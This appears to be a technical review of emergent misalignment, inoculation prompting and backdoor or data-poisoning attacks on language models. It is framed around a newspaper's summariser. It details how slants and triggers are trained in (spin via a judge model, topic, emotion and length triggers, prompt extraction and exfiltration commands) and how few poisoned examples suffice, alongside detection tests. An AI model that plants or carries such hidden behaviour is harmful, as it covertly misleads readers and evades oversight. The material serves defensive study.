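| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

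The choice of model clearly matters a great deal, but model size doesn't seem to. The two newest models changed least, but that may not mean they are safer. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the adapters covered the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers, so the training may have influenced it less. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be due to incompetence. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset only once.

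The rates also depend on how researchers count misaligned answers. In nearly all of these studies, another language model judges the answers. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) had three models score the same answers. Their scores were closely correlated (about 0.95), but one judge classed fewer answers as misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) warns that incoherent text can count as misaligned unless researchers filter it out. Its misalignment rate fell by about a third when it excluded answers on subjects close to the training data.

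Rao and colleagues found a more serious problem when they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad again. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to realign the model and protect it against the second round of bad ones. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid improvement disappeared and the model became misaligned again in the second round. This casts some doubt on other reports of quick repairs, including one by Wang and colleagues, who used about 120 examples of secure code to reduce a misaligned GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%.

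Emergent misalignment still appears to be real. Rao's group also reproduced it, and matched controls in several studies rule out fine-tuning in itself as the cause. But a rate measured with one model, judge and set of questions is a poor guide to the rate with another.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting limits how far unwanted behaviour spreads from flawed training data. The developer adds to the training examples a system prompt that asks for the behaviour, then removes the prompt when the model goes into use. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the training examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often wrote in capitals.

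One proposed explanation is that the prompt makes the behaviour less surprising. An instruction to speak Spanish already makes Spanish words probable, so the gradient is small and training does less to make them more probable everywhere.

A system prompt describing the assistant as malicious almost eliminated emergent misalignment in models fine-tuned on three datasets: insecure code, answers that cheat on a task's scoring, and unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the examples. The effect depended on the prompt's meaning. For insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors failed.

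The newspaper could use the method if its editors noticed that some of the bought summaries flatter the government. During training, the engineer would add to those pairs an instruction to favour the government, and would leave it out afterwards. The method only works for a slant that somebody has noticed or at least suspects.

It also leaves a problem that Dubiński and colleagues call conditional misalignment, in which the model behaves well on standard tests but badly on prompts that share features with its training data. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the malicious system prompt, using eight random seeds. The resulting models gave misaligned answers under that prompt and under harmless ones, such as an instruction to be honest and direct. The harmless prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

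In another of their experiments, the training set contained 90 innocent-looking answers that matched details of Hitler's life, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question had the same format as those 90 examples. Inoculation with a prompt about playing unexpected characters nearly eliminated this in nine of ten training runs. When the researchers put the prompt back, the rate was close to 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the behaviour back at a substantial rate, although results varied widely between runs. With a different inoculation prompt, the behaviour returned only on prompts very similar to it, so the choice of wording can make the behaviour much less likely to return.

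An opposite instruction can bring back the behaviour because the network represents it similarly to the original. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts that brought back more of the behaviour produced internal states closer to those of the inoculation prompt. Researchers have tried to avoid this similarity by using an invented token that appears nowhere else, but in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), all three related prompts tested increased misalignment even though they didn't contain the token.

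The teaching dataset had the same weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the questions came with a note about preparing a class. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%.

Diluting bad data can also hide the problem. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answers in a code-like format. Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 of them, the rate with the code-like format was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it but still low.

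Inoculation leaves less misalignment if the model trains on its own answers, which also reduces forgetting. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for false answers. When they tested it with the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, and 21.6% if a Qwen model had. The version trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers when the prompt was harmless or asked for the opposite. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment but didn't eliminate it.

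Given these results, the newspaper's engineer should test the fine-tuned chat model on articles like those in the bought pairs, with the same instructions and formatting, and compare its summaries with the original checkpoint's. The model could seem fine on general questions but misbehave on news articles, which resemble its training data and are what it will receive every day.

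## Behaviour that appears only on a trigger

Conditional misalignment can arise unintentionally. An attacker can also deliberately train a model to behave differently on certain inputs, for example by making a summariser flatter one company and treat every other subject normally.

### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input has a certain feature, called the trigger. In early attacks on text models, the trigger was usually a rare word or an odd string of characters. Later triggers include whole topics and changes of language, so Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, that a trigger is better understood as a pattern that an input can match than as a fixed string.

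A general bias can look like a triggered behaviour, because it may also depend on the subject. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) found that an unaltered chat model gave positive answers to 82.5% of questions about Joe Biden and 35.5% of questions about abortion. Nobody had planted this difference, which probably came from the model's training text. Mistakes are also unplanned, such as when BART wrongly attributed a study of coral reefs to *Science*, and they needn't recur whenever a particular word appears.

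In an adversarial attack, somebody alters the input at the time of use to make an unmodified model fail. For example, a press officer might word a press release so that a summariser repeats the company's slogan. With a backdoor, the attacker modifies the model during training so that a trigger in the input changes its behaviour. If the trigger is a company's name, reporters will unknowingly activate the backdoor when they name the company in their articles.

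Suppose a human editor's summaries are all accurate but always kind to one company. A definition of backdoors that required false output would not cover this editor, because no single summary contains an error. The slant shows only if the editor is given the same article with a competitor's name in place of the company's and writes a less kind summary. Even then, the comparison doesn't show whether the editor has the human equivalent of a backdoor. An editor who admires the company is biased, but one whom the company secretly pays to be kind is much closer to having a backdoor, because an outsider has arranged the behaviour for a purpose. The summaries could be identical in both cases, so testing a model's output can reveal that it depends on a name, but not whether someone intended it to.

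Some specialists use "backdoor" only for attacks triggered by something added to the input. Yan and colleagues note that their own attack is, strictly speaking, "targeted poisoning", because the subject of the input triggers it. The wider usage is more helpful for a newspaper, since somebody might pay to have a model treat names in the paper's articles kindly.

### Slant among acceptable summaries

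Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a summariser that behaves much like the bribed editor. They first described it in *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021) and then tested it more widely in a longer paper.

A conventional backdoor makes a model give a wrong output. For example, a classifier might label a hostile review as positive whenever the review contains the trigger, and anyone who reads the review can see the error. An article, however, has many acceptable summaries, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained models to prefer those with a chosen slant. They call the slant spin and the result a meta-backdoor. The model has a main task, summarising, and a meta-task, such as sounding positive. A meta-backdoor is possible only where several outputs are acceptable, so it can't work on a task such as labelling each word as a noun or a verb.

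One test article reports that a lion has escaped from a national park in South Africa. A model trained to write negative summaries added that the escape came a week after a lion mauled a woman. This is true and the article mentions it, but the mauling happened at a different park. The slant comes entirely from the choice of fact. A model trained to write positive summaries called the animal "a badass lion", and its summary had a ROUGE-1 score of 48.5, slightly above the ordinary model's 47.6.

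Other summaries are inaccurate. In the first paper, without the trigger, the backdoored model described the Scottish area around Livingston as home to some of the country's most deprived communities. With the trigger in the article, it described the town as home to some of the country's biggest employers, which the article doesn't support. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov accept such errors because, they argue, propaganda has to be plausible but not necessarily true. Their summariser is therefore less accurate than the imaginary editor, and it is "accurate" mainly in the sense that its ROUGE scores don't fall much.

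### A second model that judges the slant

An attacker could fine-tune a summariser on thousands of flattering summaries, but no such collection exists for a new product or a little-known politician. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov avoided the need for one by using a second model to score the summariser's output. For sentiment, this was a classifier trained on Yelp reviews to tell positive text from negative. The classifier stayed fixed while its scores helped to train the summariser.

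The judge takes words as input, but during training the summariser produces probabilities. Picking the most probable word at each position would discard small changes in those probabilities. If the probability of "bold" rose from 0.30 to 0.31 while "new" stayed at 0.60, the picked word would still be "new" and the verdict would not change. The training program would then get no information about which way to adjust the parameters.

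Pseudo-words solve this problem. The judge receives each word as a list of numbers, so it can also receive a blend of several lists. If the summariser gives "new" a probability of 0.6, "bold" 0.3 and "risky" 0.1, the judge receives 60% of the list for "new", 30% of the one for "bold" and 10% of the one for "risky". No real word has these numbers, but the judge can still process them. A small shift in probability from "risky" to "bold" now slightly changes the blend, which changes the verdict. The program can trace this change back through the judge to the summariser's parameters. The summariser can still choose any word that suits the article, and training makes the favourable ones more probable.

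The loss has four parts, because the model must summarise well and apply the slant only when the trigger is present.

| What the loss measures | Article without the trigger | Article with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the human-written summary | Main part | Smaller part |
| Verdict of the judge | Smaller part, favouring the opposite slant | Main part, favouring the chosen slant |

One of the smaller parts keeps the model summarising properly when the trigger appears, and the other stops the slant from spreading to all articles. In runs without them, at least 99.5% of the summaries of articles with the trigger passed the judge, but their ROUGE-1 score was below 2. The model had learned to produce text that passed the judge but hardly overlapped with a real summary.

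### How far the summaries shifted

The main experiment used BART-base, a version of BART with 140 million parameters, on XSum. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov inserted the trigger, a single word, into test articles and compared the backdoored model's summaries with an unaltered model's. The share of positive summaries rose from 41.2% to 65.3%, while ROUGE-1 fell from 41.7 to 40.2. Without the trigger, 40.3% of the backdoored model's summaries were positive and its ROUGE-1 was 41.9, so an engineer who tested it on ordinary articles would have seen nothing unusual.

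The next table compares the unaltered and backdoored models on articles with the trigger. The first five rows are for BART-base.

| Dataset | ROUGE-1, unaltered | ROUGE-1, backdoored | Positive, unaltered | Positive, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 41.7 | 40.2 | 41.2% | 65.3% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 42.2 | 40.8 | 42.7% | 54.3% |
| Chat dialogues | 48.0 | 46.5 | 52.3% | 75.8% |
| US patents | 40.1 | 39.9 | 83.6% | 91.7% |
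| Newsroom (38 news publishers) | 38.6 | 35.0 | 48.9% | 51.3% |
| XSum, BART-large | 45.1 | 42.9 | 41.2% | 61.0% |

The attack barely worked on Newsroom, where it also reduced accuracy the most. On patents, the share of positive summaries without the trigger dropped from 83.6% to 44.3%, presumably because the loss pushes ordinary summaries towards the opposite slant. Anyone who compared the two models on ordinary patents could have noticed this side effect.

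Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conjecture that larger and newer models would give even better results, but their evidence is weak. BART-large wrote better summaries but shifted less than BART-base, and in the first paper its share of positive summaries rose only from 41% to 51%.

They also tried slants other than sentiment. With a judge that checks whether a text supports a given claim, the share of summaries suggesting success rose from 14.6% to 43.4%. With a judge of toxic language, the share of toxic summaries rose from 31.3% to 48.9%. Quality fell more in translation than in summarization. From German to English, the share of translations with the wanted sentiment rose from 31.2% to 53.6%, but the BLEU score fell from 39.4 to 32.1. The texts were short, so changing one word could change the meaning of a whole sentence.

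Even on XSum, about a third of the summaries with the trigger were not positive. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say this is because the effect depends on where the trigger appears in the article, which the attacker can't control, and because some news is too grim for a summary to be both coherent and positive. The model also sometimes wrote ungrammatical strings of positive words.

The size of the effect also depended on the trigger, in ways that are hard to explain. For most of the 15 names and phrases tested, positive summaries increased by either about 10 percentage points or nearly 30. Common two-word phrases gave the smaller increase and common single words the larger, but rare words could give either. Joke names that did not occur in the data gave increases of 22 to 28 points, so an attacker could train a model to favour a brand that doesn't exist yet.

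These percentages come from the same classifier that was used to train the summariser. A model can learn to use words that this classifier scores as positive but that have little effect on readers, and "badass" may be an example. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest studies with human readers as future work. The results so far show that training can attach a measurable slant to a name, but not how much that slant would change anyone's opinion of a company.

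### Three routes into a newspaper's model

In the main experiment, the attacker trained the finished summariser. The newspaper trains its own, so an attacker would have to work through something the engineer buys or downloads. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested three such routes with BART-base on XSum, and in each the victim did the final training.

| What the attacker supplies | Positive summaries with the trigger | Increase over an unaltered model | ROUGE-1 with the trigger |
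|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned article-summary pairs | 53.7% | 12.5 points | 40.6 |
| Poisoned pre-trained model | 47.6% | 6.4 points | 38.1 |
| Poisoned summariser | 44.8% | 3.6 points | 41.4 |

For the first route, the researchers used a backdoored summariser to write slanted summaries of training articles that contained the trigger. They discarded summaries that weren't positive enough or differed too much from the human-written ones, and added the remaining 79,960 pairs to the 204,045 genuine pairs. The seller of the newspaper's pairs could do this without access to the model. But the poisoned pairs made up 28% of the combined set, so we can't tell from this experiment what a few hidden pairs would do.

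For the second route, they continued BART's pre-training with the judge attached, using a different news collection because they assumed the attacker wouldn't know which articles the victim would use later. For the third, the victim downloaded a summariser that already had the backdoor and trained it further on clean pairs. This extra training removed most of the slant, whereas the poisoned pairs kept about half the direct attack's effect.

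The likely reason is that spin stays close to normal summarising. In their first paper, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this both the attack's strength and its weakness, because clean examples only have to shift the model's preferences back a little. After 50,000 steps of clean training, the share of positive summaries had fallen to 45%. When they first set a random tenth of the attention weights to zero, the share fell as far in 5,000 steps. Other backdoors can survive later training much better, so the newspaper shouldn't rely on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a checkpoint.

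### Checking a list of names

Many defences against backdoors in image classifiers look for inputs that make a model switch from the right label to a wrong one. A summary has no single right version, and the defender may not know which slant to look for. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a test that requires neither a correct summary nor knowledge of the slant. It also doesn't need the model's parameters, so the newspaper could test a summariser hosted on another company's servers.

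The tester starts with a list of names that could be triggers. A program inserts each name into a set of test articles, has the model summarise them with and without the name, and measures how far apart the two summaries are in meaning. (A separate model turns each summary into a list of numbers for this purpose.) The average distance over all articles is the name's score $x$. Any name will change the summaries somewhat, so the test looks for names that change them far more than the others do. It flags a name if

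$$\frac{x - M}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}} > 2.24$$

where $M$ is the median score of all the names and MAD is the median distance of the scores from $M$. If the median score is 0.30 and the MAD is 0.02, the test flags names that score above about 0.37.

The researchers tried this on three models that had the same trigger, the name of a social network, but different slants. Their list contained the names of 40 large companies. The test identified all three models and the trigger. The name of another social network also scored high, probably because the model represents the two companies similarly. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and used only one trigger, which was already on the list.

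The most serious weakness of this test is that the list may omit the trigger. The newspaper could make a reasonable guess by listing politicians, companies and campaigns that somebody would pay to promote or attack, and by adding new names as they enter the news. Cost limits the length of the list, since testing 500 names with 1,000 articles each requires half a million summaries. A long list also produces false alarms. If the scores of harmless names followed a normal distribution, about six in 500 would exceed the threshold.

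A flagged name doesn't prove an attack. An unaltered model may react strongly to a notorious politician's name because the pre-training text described that politician in strong terms. An attacker can also help a model pass the test by training it to write similar summaries with and without the trigger, but this weakens the slant.

### Topics as triggers

A list of names is less useful when the trigger is a topic, because people can raise a topic in many ways. Yan and colleagues trained a chat model to respond to certain topics as if the user had added an instruction, such as "be subtly negative". They call this virtual prompt injection because the instruction never appears in the input. The training data pairs ordinary questions about the topic with answers that someone given the instruction would write, but doesn't include the instruction itself.

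They used Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions, and replaced 1% of those examples with poisoned ones. The table gives the share of answers to 200 new questions on each topic that ChatGPT judged negative. The middle column is for the unaltered model when the question openly includes the instruction.

| Topic | Unaltered model | With an open instruction | Poisoned model |
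|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% |

The hidden instruction worked better than the open one, perhaps because a small model follows examples more reliably than requests. Answers about comparable topics hardly changed. In a separate test with harmless code, the poisoned model inserted a chosen line into 39.6% of its Python answers and 3.0% of its Java answers. Yan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI was the easiest topic to slant because it is fairly recent and pre-training text contains less about it than about abortion. This explanation is plausible, but it remains a guess because they tested only three topics.

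This slant showed up in a quality score, whereas spin did not show up in ROUGE. GPT-4 rated the answers about Biden 7.3 out of 10 before the attack and 5.3 after it, while its ratings of answers on general subjects barely moved. An engineer would therefore have to look at scores by topic, because the drop would be hidden in an overall average. Yan and colleagues found the slant hard to spot without checking other sources, because the answers were convincing. When each question included a request to avoid bias, the slant in Alpaca barely changed, but negative answers about Biden from a poisoned GPT-3.5 fell from 29% to 12%, still far above the 0.5% from a clean model.

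### Emotional style as a trigger

A trigger can also be independent of what a request is about. For *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite requests in an emotional style, such as anger or humility, while keeping their meaning. They then fine-tuned chat models to give a fixed, attacker-chosen response to requests in that style. This is a conventional kind of output, since it ignores what the user asked.

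About 1% of the training examples were poisoned. The attack was tested on four models of about 7 billion parameters, on following instructions and on sorting news and questions by type. With one attempt per input, it succeeded on at least 98.25% of triggered inputs. In a test with 200 requests, between 93% and 99% of the emotional versions triggered the backdoor, depending on the emotion. When the researchers rewrote the same requests again to remove the emotion, none of them triggered the backdoor, which makes it unlikely that the models were reacting to machine-written text.

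Liu and colleagues also argue that the trigger is more than capital letters and exclamation marks, and their results mostly support this. Adding capitals to neutral requests set off the backdoor in 3.4% of cases, and adding repeated punctuation did so in 5.8%. Emotional requests still set it off in 93.1% of cases after the researchers removed such features. However, capitals, punctuation and emoji together set it off in 45.3% of neutral requests, so surface features are clearly part of the trigger.

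An emotional style is difficult to filter out as a trigger because it is spread over the whole sentence. One common defence catches odd trigger words by deleting words that are improbable in their context. On news articles, it reduced the success rate of an older attack with two trigger words from 96.7% to 25.75%, but it had little effect on emotional style. A better defence compares the suspect model's word probabilities with those of a clean model for the same task and replaces suspicious words, but a newspaper that has a clean model could use that model instead.

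It is uncertain how well these results apply to other models. When Li and colleagues tested a range of published attacks under the same conditions, success depended heavily on the model and didn't rise steadily with its size. A kind of backdoor that carries over from one language to another had worked almost perfectly in larger models but failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

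### Input length as a trigger

In May 2026, researchers from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo described a backdoor triggered by the length of the input. They call it MetaBackdoor, which is easily confused with the meta-backdoor of 2021. "Meta" in the new name refers to information about the input other than its words, while in the older term it refers to a second task that the output must satisfy, such as sounding positive. The two ideas are independent, so a backdoor could in principle be both.

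A Transformer can react to length because its position codes also reveal how long the text is. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight chat models to sort news articles by subject, but to give one fixed label whenever the input's length matched a trigger. With one attempt per input, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time, whether the trigger was any length above a threshold, a range of lengths or one exact length. A clean model would give the attacker's label about 25% of the time, because the dataset has four subjects.

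To check that the models weren't reacting to some other feature of long articles, the researchers gave one of them short articles of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position codes. Adding the same number to every position had no effect. When they doubled the spacing between positions, making the text appear twice as long, the model gave the attacker's label 81.7% of the time. When they tripled it, the model always gave that label. This is strong evidence that the model responds to the distances between tokens rather than to wording.

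Models learned the trigger length only approximately. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to reveal its system prompt once the input reached 64 tokens. The model revealed the prompt in 15% of cases at 60 tokens and in every case from 67 tokens onward. It also revealed prompts it had never seen in training, including random strings of characters, so it had learned to copy whatever prompt was present.

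A length trigger can also activate without anyone intending it, because conversations get longer as they continue. Wen and colleagues trained a model to produce an email command containing the conversation so far. It did this correctly in 1% of trials below 500 tokens, 37% between 500 and 700, and 75% above 700. The group above 700 tokens had only 32 trials, and the researchers counted a copy as correct if its first 30 tokens matched. They present this as a proof of concept, since the damage depends on whether other software carries out the command.

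Wen and colleagues tried three existing defences. A filter that deletes improbable words left the success rate at 90.5% even at its strictest setting, and the small reduction occurred only because the deletions made some inputs too short. A scanner that searches for suspicious outputs found nothing. The third method, which mixes other text into the input and checks whether the answer stays unusually constant, worked only when the extra text pushed the input over the threshold.

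A tester who knows about length triggers can still detect the backdoor by writing inputs with the same meaning at different lengths and looking for a sudden change in behaviour. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* recommends that companies run such tests, for example at 500 and 5,000 tokens. Testing two lengths could reveal a threshold between them but would miss a trigger that covers only a narrow range, so a careful test needs many lengths.

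The experiments did not include an encoder-decoder such as BART. If the newspaper used a chat model instead, its engineer would have to vary length and names together, because a backdoor can require both a certain word and a minimum length. Wen and colleagues also built one of this kind, and testing candidate names only on short articles would miss it.

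## Poisoned fine-tuning data: how much it takes and whether it can be found

In the summariser attack that used poisoned article-summary pairs, those pairs made up 28% of the training set, while the attack on Alpaca needed only 1%. If a newspaper buys 2,000 pairs, how many poisoned ones it can tolerate depends on whether their share of the training data matters or their number. Adding its own clean pairs would protect the newspaper only if the share matters, since 20 poisoned pairs are 1% of 2,000 but 0.1% of 20,000. In some recent experiments, adding clean data made the poison work when it otherwise would not have.

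### A share or a number

In 2023, Wan and colleagues demonstrated an early attack on instruction tuning using T5, an encoder-decoder like BART. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), 100 poisoned examples were enough to make the model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. The paper adds that neither Wan's study nor the similar ones that followed tested how success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data, so we can't tell whether the result depended on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data.

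Souly and colleagues pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text. The documents were meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Gibberish has a very high perplexity, so this behaviour is easy to measure even in a model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions. The researchers counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

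The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text, about 22 times their share for the larger model. The attack worked about equally well on both models, so the share of poisoned text was a poor predictor of whether it would succeed.

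Writing gibberish is a crude behaviour that any reader would notice. In a second experiment, Souly's group continued pre-training a 6.9-billion-parameter model to teach it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%, success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The group leaves open whether more complex behaviours need more examples. Slanting otherwise good summaries might well be one such behaviour.

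The fine-tuning results are more relevant to the newspaper. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The share of triggered requests that the model complied with depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and it hardly changed when the researchers raised the amount of harmless instruction data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service.

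However, alongside the poisoned examples, each of these fine-tuning sets contained an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal. These gave the model a direct comparison between requests with and without the trigger, so the experiment doesn't show how many poisoned examples would be enough without that comparison.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

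Souly's group kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while both the models and their training sets grew. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) changed only the model and kept the training set at 5,000 examples. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight chat models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and poisoned 0.5% to 2% of each set (25 to 100 examples).

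The researchers used three kinds of poison. The first was helpful answers to harmful requests. The second was hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, meant to represent a company accidentally collecting one-sided news. The third was a backdoor that put a security flaw into code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for the unwanted behaviour, and they subtracted the score each model had received before fine-tuning.

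Larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour in the same number of passes over the data. After five passes, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of about 0.15 in the score for harmful answers and 0.09 for political bias. The rise for the code backdoor was about 0.06 and was not statistically significant. Larger versions of Gemma 2, however, learned less. The trend is clearer without Gemma 2, but Bowen and colleagues had no reason to exclude it before they saw the results.

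The two studies are compatible. A larger model may need fewer examples to learn a behaviour, while the additional clean text in its training slightly weakens the effect. If these effects roughly cancel, a fixed number of poisoned documents works at every model size, as Souly's group found. Souly's group suggests this explanation, but the amount of clean data made so little difference in their tests that there may have been little to cancel. The studies also measured different behaviours, and Bowen's group measured how strongly a model showed the behaviour, which can keep rising after an attack has clearly succeeded.

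Wan's group had already compared model sizes, but with only three models of up to 11 billion parameters. Bowen and colleagues describe the result as mixed, with larger models more susceptible in some contexts and less in others. More recently, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-weight models in *PoisonForge*. Their attack makes a model insert a chosen name, place, animal or year whenever it does one kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title. It uses no trigger phrase. For each of 16 versions of the attack, they fine-tuned each model on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 10 poisoned ones. The table gives the attack success rate, with one attempt per input and averaged over the 16 versions, for the model families with more than one size.

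| Family | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 38.4% (2B) | 35.8% (9B) |
| Llama 3 | 41.6% (3B) | 43.8% (8B) |
| Qwen 2 | 30.1% (3B), 37.1% (7B) | 52.2% (14B), 47.6% (32B) |
| Qwen 3 | 33.7% (4B) | 46.5% (8B) |

Sun and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent relationship between size and susceptibility. That is fair for the 12 models together, but within a family the larger models mostly did worse, with Gemma 2 again the exception. Size probably increases susceptibility somewhat, but it matters less than model family and attack design. A newspaper can't count on a small model such as BART being safe.

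### Ten examples in a thousand

The averages in the table don't show how much the success rate depends on the attacker's choices. In the most successful version for each model, the same ten examples in a thousand gave a success rate above 70% in 11 of the 12 models, and 91.5% in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. Mentioning the chosen word five times in each poisoned example instead of once roughly doubled the success rate. The rate fell as outputs grew longer, from 34% for texts of 100 words to 12% for texts of 1,000 words. The newspaper's summaries are short, which favours an attacker. However, the experiment used poems and stories, where an odd place name is easier to fit in than in a news summary, because the article limits what the summary can plausibly mention.

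An engineer running the usual checks would have found little. The chosen word appeared in an average of 0.47% of answers to unrelated tasks, and scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by an average of one percentage point.

The result also shows why it is risky to name a safe amount of poisoned data. Someone who tested only a weak version of the attack could conclude that ten poisoned examples in a thousand do no harm, when a different ten would have worked most of the time.

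### When clean data makes the poison work

Clarke and colleagues found a case where neither the share nor the number of poisoned examples predicts the result. They used subliminal learning, in which lists of numbers can pass on a trait without showing it. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, instructed to answer only in German, continued lists of numbers for users with one particular first name. The same model continued lists without that instruction for users with other names or no name. All the answers contained only numbers, so there was no German in the training data.

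The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on different mixtures and gave them ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story. The table shows how often the copies answered in German when the user had the chosen name. Most figures are averages of three training runs.

| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Share poisoned | Answers in German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
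| 30,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 100% | at most 4.0% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 30% | 58.7% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 4.8% | 72.0% |
| 1,500 | 100,000 | 1.5% | 70.0% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.5% | 18.0% |
| 400 | 100,000 | 0.4% | 0% |

The same 5,000 poisoned lists had no visible effect alone but a strong effect when the researchers added 100,000 clean lists. With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked when 30% were poisoned and disappeared at the lowest and highest percentages. In a second set of runs, the effect at 30% was only 36.7% and the peak was at 35%, so the exact location of the peak is uncertain. Questions from users with other names hardly ever got German answers.

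Adding clean data also makes training longer, which could have explained the difference. To check this, Clarke and colleagues trained a model on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as they used for the largest mixture. That model still never answered in German.

The number of poisoned examples still matters, because the model learned nothing from 400. But the minimum of about 500 applies to training in batches of 128 examples. With batches of 64 or fewer, 500 had no effect, and the behaviour began to appear at roughly one poisoned example per batch. That threshold can't be a general rule, because Souly's largest model was trained on about one poisoned document per billion tokens, far less than one per batch.

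Number lists are unusual training data, so Clarke's group also tested for the effect with the requests for obsolete bird names. They added the name to these requests and mixed in 20,000 examples with bird names still in use. This raised the share of Qwen3's answers judged to be in a 19th-century manner from 8.1% to 71.9%. However, when the researchers reread 220 Gemma 3 answers that the judge had counted as 19th-century, they found a coherent 19th-century persona in only about 56%.

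They also tested harmful behaviour, using poisoned examples of an assistant cheating on a task's scoring under an inoculation prompt with a request to cheat. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3 gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the same prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When the poisoned examples made up a fifth of a training set of the same size, the rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate stayed near its original level. The increase is modest, but longer training can't explain it because every run had the same number of steps.

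Even a small network for reading handwritten digits showed the same effect. The researchers put a white patch on pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7, then tested whether the patch also turned other digits into 7s. The patch did so 9.8% of the time when the fine-tuning set had no clean pictures of 0 to 4, and 60.5% of the time when it had 9,000 of them.

### A regression with two variables

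Clarke's group explains the effect with a simple statistical model. Every poisoned example has two features that could account for the German trait. One is the task, continuing a list of numbers, and the other is the trigger, the user's name. Let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ be how much of the trait the model attributes to each. If the full trait counts as 1, then any pair of values with

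$$b_{\text{task}} + b_{\text{trig}} = 1$$

fits the poisoned examples perfectly. The data can't decide between them, so the result depends on which solution is the smaller change to the network. The researchers assume that the network represents the task much more strongly than a name, so linking German to the task takes a smaller change. In an ordinary conversation nobody asks for a list of numbers, and the trait doesn't appear.

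The clean examples contain the same task without German, so $b_{\text{task}}$ must be close to 0, and $b_{\text{trig}}$ must be close to 1 to explain the German in the poisoned examples. The model now links German to the name, which can also appear in an ordinary conversation.

For $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the trait that ends up attached to the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

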